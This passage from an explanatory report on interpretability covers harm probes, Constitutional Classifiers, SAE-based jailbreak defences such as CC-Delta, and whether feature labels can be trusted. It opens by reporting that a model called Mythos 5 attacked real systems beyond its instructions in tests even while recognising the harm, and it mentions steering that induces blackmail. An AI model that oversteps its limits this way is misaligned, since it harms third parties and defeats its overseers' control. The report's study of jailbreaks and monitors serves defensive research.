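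Even an accurate reading of a "this is real" signal wouldn't show why Claude acted as it did. Claude may not have used the information behind the signal, just as it used little of the objection behind "BUT". The signal also doesn't show that Claude was hiding anything, because a model leaves most of what it represents unsaid. Only an intervention such as the blackmail ablation can show that a signal was among the reasons for a choice, and even that ablation identified only one of several influences.

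Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the original run, Claude had clearly said so at about 1% of steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment when Claude was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which Claude acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package there.

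In July, Mythos 5 had also gone beyond its instructions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. For the institute's own inquiry, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it could recognise the danger and, when asked directly, said that an attack would harm real people.

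## Can concept directions and features catch or block harmful requests?

As the attacks by Mythos 5 show, developers can't count on a model to act on a danger that it recognises. They could use a detector to find the danger signal in the activations and block the reply, or steer the model towards refusing. A detector leaves the model unchanged, but steering changes the activations, usually on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so it can make the model worse at ordinary work.

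### A linear probe in a commercial defence

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) describes a defence that used two language models as filters. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) also found jailbreaks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless on its own.

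Anthropic's next filter read the prompt and reply together. It roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks per attempt, but cost 50% more to run than the original pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues used linear probes, which reuse activations the protected model has already computed. They estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

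Their probe scores the activations from all layers at each token, so it can stop a reply partway through. Scoring each token makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during those sentences.

To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position t in the exchange its own weight in the training loss:

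w_t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Here z_t is the probe's score at position t, and a positive score means "harmful". Suppose the probe gives an exchange the scores −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight, which changes the loss as follows:

| Correct label for the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

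The probe receives almost no penalty for treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but the penalty for the false alarm at the end of a harmless exchange triples. This suits a filter that cuts off the rest of the reply after a single alarm.

Each score is also an average over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't get the text classified as harmful. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is −0.44, which still counts as harmless.

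Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than a small separate filter and almost as well as a larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Averaging the probe's scores with the larger filter's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two filters' scores. The larger filter's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller filter's. This may be because the probe reads what the protected model has computed, while the filters process the text separately.

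### What the probe improved

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The decision depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for Haiku. Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. For every million requests, the probe passed on about 55,000, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal. Some of those 500 may have deserved a refusal, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%.

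The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an undefended model's.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
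| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the system with the probe needs less compute. It refused slightly more traffic than the two designs just before it. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the January 2025 system, but their own version of that January design refused only 0.073%.

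The evidence that the probe made the system harder to jailbreak is weak. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is not clearly better than the 1.7 expected on average at the previous design's rate. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. But the paid red-teamers had not found one against the previous design either, and outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

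The probe reads the response as well as the prompt, which should help with attacks like CodeAttack, where Chua and colleagues found the harm signal only in the response. The results cover only weapons, and other dangers need their own tests. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model cheats to earn a reward. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that monitors that read activations are increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

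### SAE features compared with plain probes

SAE features seem well suited to detecting harmful requests. If a dictionary already has a feature for nerve agents, a detector might need only a few examples to learn to use it, and people could see what the detector relies on. Anthropic's October 2024 note *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* reported that classifiers built on SAE features did slightly better than those built on raw activations.

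That result came from a single dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, repeated the comparison on 113 datasets. Most have nothing to do with safety, such as one that tests whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token, encoded them with a Gemma Scope SAE, and kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on those features and compared it with five methods that used the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network.

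Someone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat other methods by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each dataset using validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

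Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage even when data was poor. They tried as few as two training examples, and classes that made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. They also flipped up to half the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

They traced part of the disagreement with Anthropic's note to the baseline. Anthropic's classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and the comparison classifier did the same with each raw number in the activations. This is unfair to the raw activations, because a single number in the residual stream has no particular meaning. A better baseline learns which tokens to draw on and combines their whole activations. The SAE probes' success depended heavily on what they were up against:

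| What the probes could use | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Both used the last token | 2.2% |
| The SAE probe used all tokens, the baseline only the last | 19.6% |
| Both could use all tokens | 8.7% |

Kantamneni and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Those baselines used only one token.

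In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well SAE probes detect harmful requests. Plain linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in prompts unlike their training data. Probes limited to a small set of SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Plain probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

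AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection, and prompting was the best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

### Whether a feature keeps firing when the text changes

A detector has to work on text that differs from its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on such text using eight datasets, for example by translating the test prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The probes often did worse than logistic regression.

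In one dataset, the task is to identify sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A feature that responds to living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

To check whether irrelevant features were causing such failures, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room sentences and 0.052 on another dataset, far less than it had fallen when the text was changed. The main problem seems to be that even relevant features can depend on particular wording.

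The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond in several languages, so some features are more general. But a label such as "mentions of living rooms" doesn't show how general a feature is. A monitor that relies on a few features therefore needs testing in every language and style of text it will be used on.

These tests measure how a feature's reading responds to ordinary changes in text. A safety monitor also has to pass a harder test, which these don't cover: how the reading responds when someone deliberately tries to change it.

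### Where features and neurons can still help

SAE features can help researchers find problems in a detector's training data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. When three language models voted on a sample of the dataset, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also revealed mislabelled sentences, but the single feature classified them more accurately. A feature like this could help people review a large set of requests with unreliable harm labels.

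In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that responds mainly to full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. A harm detector could learn a similar shortcut. The researchers also found this problem using logistic regression, but they first had to run the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and look at what it responded to, whereas the SAE feature already had a description.

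Developers may have no labelled examples of a new kind of danger to train a probe on. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested in November 2026 can be used without such examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects neurons using descriptions of what they respond to, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens words. Trained classifiers usually do better, so neurons seem most useful until labelled examples are available. Using neurons also doesn't require training a dictionary. For steering, adding a neuron's fixed vector worked about as well as trained methods.

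### How CC-Delta chooses what to change

A defence can also try to undo what a jailbreak does to the activations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, developed a method for this called CC-Delta. It compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it:

1. Average each SAE feature's strength over the tokens of the request, first on its own and then inside the jailbreak. Subtract the second average from the first.
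2. Repeat this for 2,020 pairs of prompts. Discard any feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, since it probably reflects the jailbreaks' shared style.
3. Test whether each remaining feature changes consistently in one direction, and correct for the tens of thousands of features tested.
4. Rank the features that pass by their median change divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.
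5. While the model runs, add each chosen feature's average change, multiplied by a strength α.

Comparing only the request's tokens keeps the jailbreak's words out of the average, so any difference must come from how the surrounding text changes the model's processing of the request.

The statistical test matters because averages can mislead. These three invented features have the same average change over six requests:

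| Feature | Changes | Mean | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4, 0, 2.6, 2.2, 2.5, 2.3 | 2 | 2.35 | Kept |
| B | 0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | Discarded, because one request causes the whole effect |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | Discarded, because it changes every time |

In practice, six requests would be too few for A to pass after the correction, but a pattern like A's would pass easily with thousands of pairs.

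### Why the defence reduces to one vector

CC-Delta appears to need the SAE at every token, to encode the activation, shift the chosen features and decode the result. But the encoding cancels out. Let h be the activation, z its feature strengths, W the matrix of feature directions, b the decoder's constant and s the shift. The SAE rebuilds h imperfectly, so the method adds back the reconstruction error, h − (Wz + b):

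new activation = W(z + s) + b + h − (Wz + b) = h + Ws

Only Ws is left, and it is the same for every token and every prompt. For example, if CC-Delta shifts a feature with the direction (0, 1) by 2 and one with the direction (0.6, 0.8) by 1, it always adds (0.6, 2.8). Assogba and colleagues confirmed that running the SAE and adding the vector give almost exactly the same result, but running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long.

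CC-Delta is therefore ordinary steering, with the SAE used only to choose the vector. Any advantage over a difference in means must come from choosing a better vector.

Tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this. CC-Delta had a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness when Assogba and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt instead of only the request's tokens, or left out the statistical filtering. When they did both, the model became safe but nearly useless. Computing an ordinary difference in means from only the request's tokens did not help, because the resulting vector no longer improved safety.

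The chosen features are not obviously about harm. The top feature in Llama has a label about freedom of speech, and others have labels about musicians or healthy drinks. All of the top 25 activated more weakly in jailbreak prompts, which fits the finding that jailbreaks suppress signals the model would otherwise use to refuse.

### Thirteen attacks on four models

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on 12 fixed jailbreaks and on PAIR, which keeps rewording a request in response to the model's replies. They built the vectors from five of the fixed jailbreaks, so seven of the 12 were new to the method. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the model's replies.

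Stronger steering makes a model safer but less useful. The table therefore uses the safest settings that lower scores for general knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 10 percentage points each. It covers the 12 fixed jailbreaks and includes two defences that don't change the activations. One adds a safety reminder to the prompt, and the other uses OpenAI's moderation filter to block harmful prompts.

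| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Difference in means | Safety reminder | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta was much better than the difference in means on Qwen and Llama, but barely better on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, the reminder worked better and barely changed usefulness. The moderation filter did best on all four models, although these figures don't include any harmless prompts it would have blocked.

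CC-Delta's main drawback was weaker instruction following, where scores fell by 7 to 9 points at these settings. General knowledge scores fell by less than 3. Stronger settings raised safety scores to about 99 on every model, but the replies were then mostly incoherent. The safety score counts any harmless reply as safe, including nonsense.

CC-Delta did better than the difference in means in all four models on the seven new jailbreaks, but did worse in Gemma 2 9B on the five jailbreaks used to build it. Its advantage is therefore clearest on unfamiliar attacks, which are the most important for a defence to handle.

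PAIR was much harder to stop. These are the safety scores when each measure of usefulness could fall by up to 25 points, with the moderation filter now checking the model's replies:

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Difference in means | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
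| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

CC-Delta beat the filter on three of the models but lowered the average of the three usefulness measures by 8 to 13 points. With the stricter 10-point limit, the filter did better on all four models. Assogba and colleagues suggest using both, since a filter works on any model and steering can achieve greater safety.

### When steering refusal harms everything else

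An earlier attempt to steer with SAE features had worse results. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked it one dangerous question and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They raised each feature's activation in turn and chose the feature that most reliably increased refusals of harmful requests. They then held its activation at 10 or 12 while the model ran.

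The table shows refusals on a benchmark called WildGuard, and accuracy on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Defence | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

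The feature made the model refuse far more harmful requests, but also many more harmless ones. In attacks spread over several messages, holding the feature's activation at 12 cut the average success rate from 55.9% to 32.6%. The written instruction cut the rate to 29.4% and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers, so its test scores dropped because it got more questions wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. To test whether refusal was the cause, they strengthened a feature for philosophy instead. This could lower the scores even more, so the damage seems to come from the steering method rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

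Holding a feature at a fixed value steers the model whatever the text is about. If the feature is normally inactive, holding it at 12 adds 12 times its direction at nearly every token. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0% while the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

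Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between detecting and steering. A detector benefits from any information that helps separate the two classes, so it loses accuracy when an SAE discards some of the activation. A steering vector should change as little as possible other than its target, so dropping most features can improve it by removing differences unrelated to the jailbreak. This would explain how SAEs can be worse than raw activations for probes but better for CC-Delta.

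The baselines also differ. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with well-tuned methods trained on the same labelled examples, while CC-Delta's closest baseline was a simple difference in means. A safety reminder or an external filter was harder to beat at mild settings.

Assogba and colleagues attribute the poor results of O'Brien's team and AxBench to steering with only a handful of features, whereas CC-Delta often needed tens or hundreds. Assogba's team also chose its features from 2,020 pairs of prompts, while O'Brien's team took its candidates from one refusal. But CC-Delta ruined the models' replies at its strongest settings, so part of the difference comes from how strongly each team steered.

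The results on unfamiliar text conflict less than they seem to. When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language or subject of the text, features tied to particular words stopped responding. CC-Delta was tested on new jailbreaks, but it adds the same vector for every prompt, so it doesn't depend on any feature responding.

CC-Delta affects harmless requests for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. A linear probe could do this with very little computation. If it flagged about 5.5% of traffic, as the probe in Anthropic's system does, the other 94.5% of requests would run on the unsteered model.

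## Does a feature's label say what the feature does?

Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A label can be misleading if those texts are too similar, and even an accurate description of them can reveal little about how the feature affects the output. For example, some of the features that CC-Delta adjusts to resist jailbreaks have labels about musicians or healthy drinks. Either those labels are wrong, or the features affect the model in ways the labels don't describe.

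### A bomb-making feature that fires on usernames

When Anthropic published its graphs of the failed jailbreak in April 2025, some of the features appeared to be specifically about making bombs. This seemed to contradict the researchers' claim that no such feature was behind the refusal. They had labelled the features using an internal dataset, but the published displays drew their examples from a narrower public one. To show the difference, they wrote short prompts and compared one feature's activation with its highest value in the public display:

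| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombay" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| The start of a piece of Python code named "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

Three harmless prompts activated the feature more strongly than anything in the display. A better label would be "the word 'bomb' in any sense". A monitor that used the feature to detect bomb-making would flag questions about slang.

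The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated the same neuron described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

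Annotators then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Random directions can look meaningful because a model gives similar sentences similar activations. Suppose sentences about chess have activations near (3, 1), those about cooking near (−1, 2), and those about law near (0, −3). Along the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8), they score 2.6, 1.0 and −2.4, so the top examples are all about chess. In a dataset without chess, the top examples along the same direction would all be about cooking.

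The BERT study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that it gave no confidence intervals. SAE features mostly did better than random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. The BERT result is therefore a reason to test labels on several kinds of text, but it doesn't show that SAE labels are meaningless.

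### Two features for green

In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder features in similar layers that were both active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Both responded to the word "green", mostly in computer code, and directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

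The two features connected to different features in later layers. The one that had no effect fed features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The other fed features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the hex feature should matter for a question about hex codes. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

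The "virtual weight" between two features measures how strongly one feature, by writing its direction to the residual stream, raises or lowers the other's activation. But features share a limited number of dimensions, so some weights are large only by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model, where the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data.

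Anthropic's measure, TWERA, adjusts the weight between two features using statistics on when they are active together. In a simplified version, a weight of 5 between features that are never active together would count as 0 (5 × 0), and a weight of 1 between features that are active together half the time would count as 0.5 (1 × 0.5).

To test whether these connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. The score is

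normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5.

| What Claude saw for each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and the words the feature directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Top texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did little better than guessing when it had only the activating texts, which are the usual basis for a label. Its score was 0.457, which in a group of four corresponds to an average place of 2.4 for the correct feature. With downstream connections, the score improved to 0.355, or an average place of 2.1, but its predictions were still far from reliable. The researchers chose these groups because their features looked alike, so the scores don't show how often an ordinary label misleads.

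Anthropic found the same problem with features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Several features had similar activating texts, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Anthropic tested these features by steering Haiku in the blackmail scenario, which it usually recognises as a test and refuses to go along with. Steering with the feature linked to acting on desperation made the model attempt blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect.

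An auditor who picked one of the other features by its label might have concluded that desperation plays no part in blackmail. The evidence comes from one scenario with no reported rates, but it fits what Sofroniew and colleagues found when they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their "desperate" direction.

### How often the label and the effect differ

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two descriptions for each of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2, one based on the texts that activate the feature and one based on the words the feature promotes. The two descriptions were similar for only 41% of the features. For 23%, the promoted words pointed to a broader concept than the texts did, and for another 23%, the two descriptions covered different parts of what the feature does. The remaining 13% had no clear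 connection. All of the descriptions had passed accuracy tests, so bad labelling can't explain the differences.

One feature in the study is active on text about business and finance but promotes words about war, which helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating texts would leave out the feature's effect on words about war.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested how well labels predict the effect of steering. A language model read a label and three sets of text, then had to pick the set that the studied model had written while steered with the labelled feature. The other two sets came from steering with random features, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on texts that activate the feature, and 57% with labels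 based on words the feature promotes. These labels therefore give some information about a feature's effect, but not much. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results.

The words a feature promotes can even help find text that activates it when the feature seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these words to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the apparently dead residual-stream features they tried and 9% of the MLP features. Some "dead" features may respond to text that the original dataset lacked.

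Whether a label describes what a feature does also depends partly on where the feature sits in the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well they match the words that activate them (the input score) and how well they promote matching words in the output (the output score). Features in the first half of each model tended to score well only on the input, and those in the last third only on the output. For example, steering at high strength with an early feature that fires on the word "primary" made the model repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing "primary school". A late feature for hair had an input score of zero, yet steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

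This partly explains why SAEs did so badly at steering in AxBench. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average SAE steering score in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546. That is better than difference in means (0.322) but still much worse than prompting (1.075).

### When steering changes more than the label says

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with factors from −20 to 20 and measured general knowledge, nine kinds of social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration. Between −5 and 5, steering changed the model's answers without much loss of knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. The same range worked for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

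Within it, some features did what their labels suggested. Steering towards "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. But other effects went well outside the label:

| Feature, steered from −5 to 5 | Expected effect | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

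A feature about immigration changed answers about immigration by only 3.9%, less than the anti-abortion feature did. Calling the rise in gender bias "expected" is also odd, since the label mentions awareness of bias. The researchers point out that a label gives the topic of the texts that activate a feature and doesn't show whether the feature will increase or reduce bias.

The effect on immigration could be a flaw in steering, or the label could be too narrow. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, and the researchers also suspect that the concepts are correlated. A feature that fires mainly on anti-abortion text could therefore still push the model towards a conservative speaker, who would probably oppose immigration too. In a small comparison, changing the prompt had similar side effects, which suggests that steering isn't the only cause.

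The measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some effects may have come from the model misreading the question.

Later studies have found side effects in other models and with other methods. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards traits unrelated to safety can make a model easier or harder to jailbreak, and that the trait's name is a poor predictor of which. The study suggests that the cause may be overlap with the directions that control refusal. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a trait's direction is (−0.28, 0.96), adding five times the trait direction lowers the activation's refusal component by 1.4.

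Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict such problems without steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistently steering changed the output across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Simple statistics about a feature, none of which used its label, predicted both to some extent. The most useful statistic differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was how close a feature's direction was to other features' directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of disturbance was how strongly the feature directly changed the scores of output words. Llama features that were predicted to steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent across contexts.

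O'Brien and colleagues found that steering with their philosophy feature also lowered scores on unrelated tests. They suggest that a larger dictionary with more specific features might allow more precise steering.

### Testing a feature labelled "harmful request"

Anthropic's April 2025 graphs also included a feature that the researchers had labelled as responding to harmful requests. They tested it in the same way as the bomb feature:

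| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| "How do I make a bomb?" | 78.8% |
| "What's in The Anarchist Cookbook?" | 78.2% |
| "harmful content, e.g., advice on planning attacks" | 70.3% |
| "How do you make a chemical weapon?" | 67.6% |

The feature activates on more than bombs, which supports the label. But asking what a notorious book contains isn't clearly harmful, and the third prompt isn't a request. The label "mentions of notorious dangerous material" would fit these four results at least as well.

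Testing the feature on more varied inputs could help decide between the two labels. A feature for harmful requests should also fire on polite requests for help with fraud or stalking, in several languages and without any alarming words. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one reason it might not. A general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one fires, so a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra. A "harmful request" feature could fail to fire on questions about drugs because a drug feature fires instead.

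Researchers also need negative examples, texts that should not activate the feature. Random texts make poor ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random sample will rarely contain the same words in a different context. Texts that resemble the activating ones are more informative, such as a news report about a bombing, a question about detecting a bomb, or the question about killing a Python process.

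Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how demanding such tests can be. They selected the features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For 248 of the others, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning to try to avoid activating it. None of the 248 passed. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, but no feature tested qualified as a reasoning feature by itself.

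Their explanation also applies to harm. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as a typical phrase, and a varied remainder of 100 perpendicular directions, each of strength 0.1. The two parts are equally large, since 100 × 0.1² = 1². With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.4, the best code subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets any negative result to zero. This reduces the cue to 0.8 and removes the remainder. If harmful requests share a few typical phrases but otherwise vary widely, an SAE may learn the phrases.

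A feature that passed these tests could be used in a monitor, which only has to read its activation. Showing that the feature contributes to refusals requires evidence about its effects. It should connect downstream to refusal features, as the general harmful-request features in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. If it connected mainly to features for writing news reports about crime, "text about harmful requests" would be a better label.

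The effect should also appear at normal activation strengths. Removing the feature while the model reads a real harmful request should make a refusal less likely, and raising it on a harmless request to the level seen on harmful ones should make a refusal more likely. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can trigger otherwise inactive pathways. Anthropic's ranking test has this weakness because it multiplied features' strengths by negative numbers instead of removing the features. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to check for this. Its steered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, which is within the normal variation between prompts.

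Finally, random features or directions should not have the same effect. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations, random directions did almost nothing in five of six models and caused erratic changes in the sixth. But when He and colleagues steered with a random feature, refusals fell almost to zero for both harmful and harmless requests. If they had tried only a feature labelled "harmful request" and seen refusals disappear, they could easily have taken this as evidence for the label, even though an unrelated feature has the same effect. A fair test would compare the labelled feature with many random ones from the same layer, at the same strength.

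## Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

Even a feature with an accurate label and a real effect on the output may not be one of the units the model computes with. An SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, whether or not the model works that way. If the features were the model's own units, an SAE trained on a network that had learned nothing should not produce equally good ones, and training the SAE again should produce the same set. Each feature should also fire whenever its concept is present, and together the features should account for the whole activation. Researchers have tested all four expectations, and SAEs fall short of each to some degree.

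### Interpretable features in random networks

Bricken and colleagues could easily tell the features of their one-layer model from those of a scrambled copy. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

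| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, at the same scale as the learned ones | Random, but fixed for each token |
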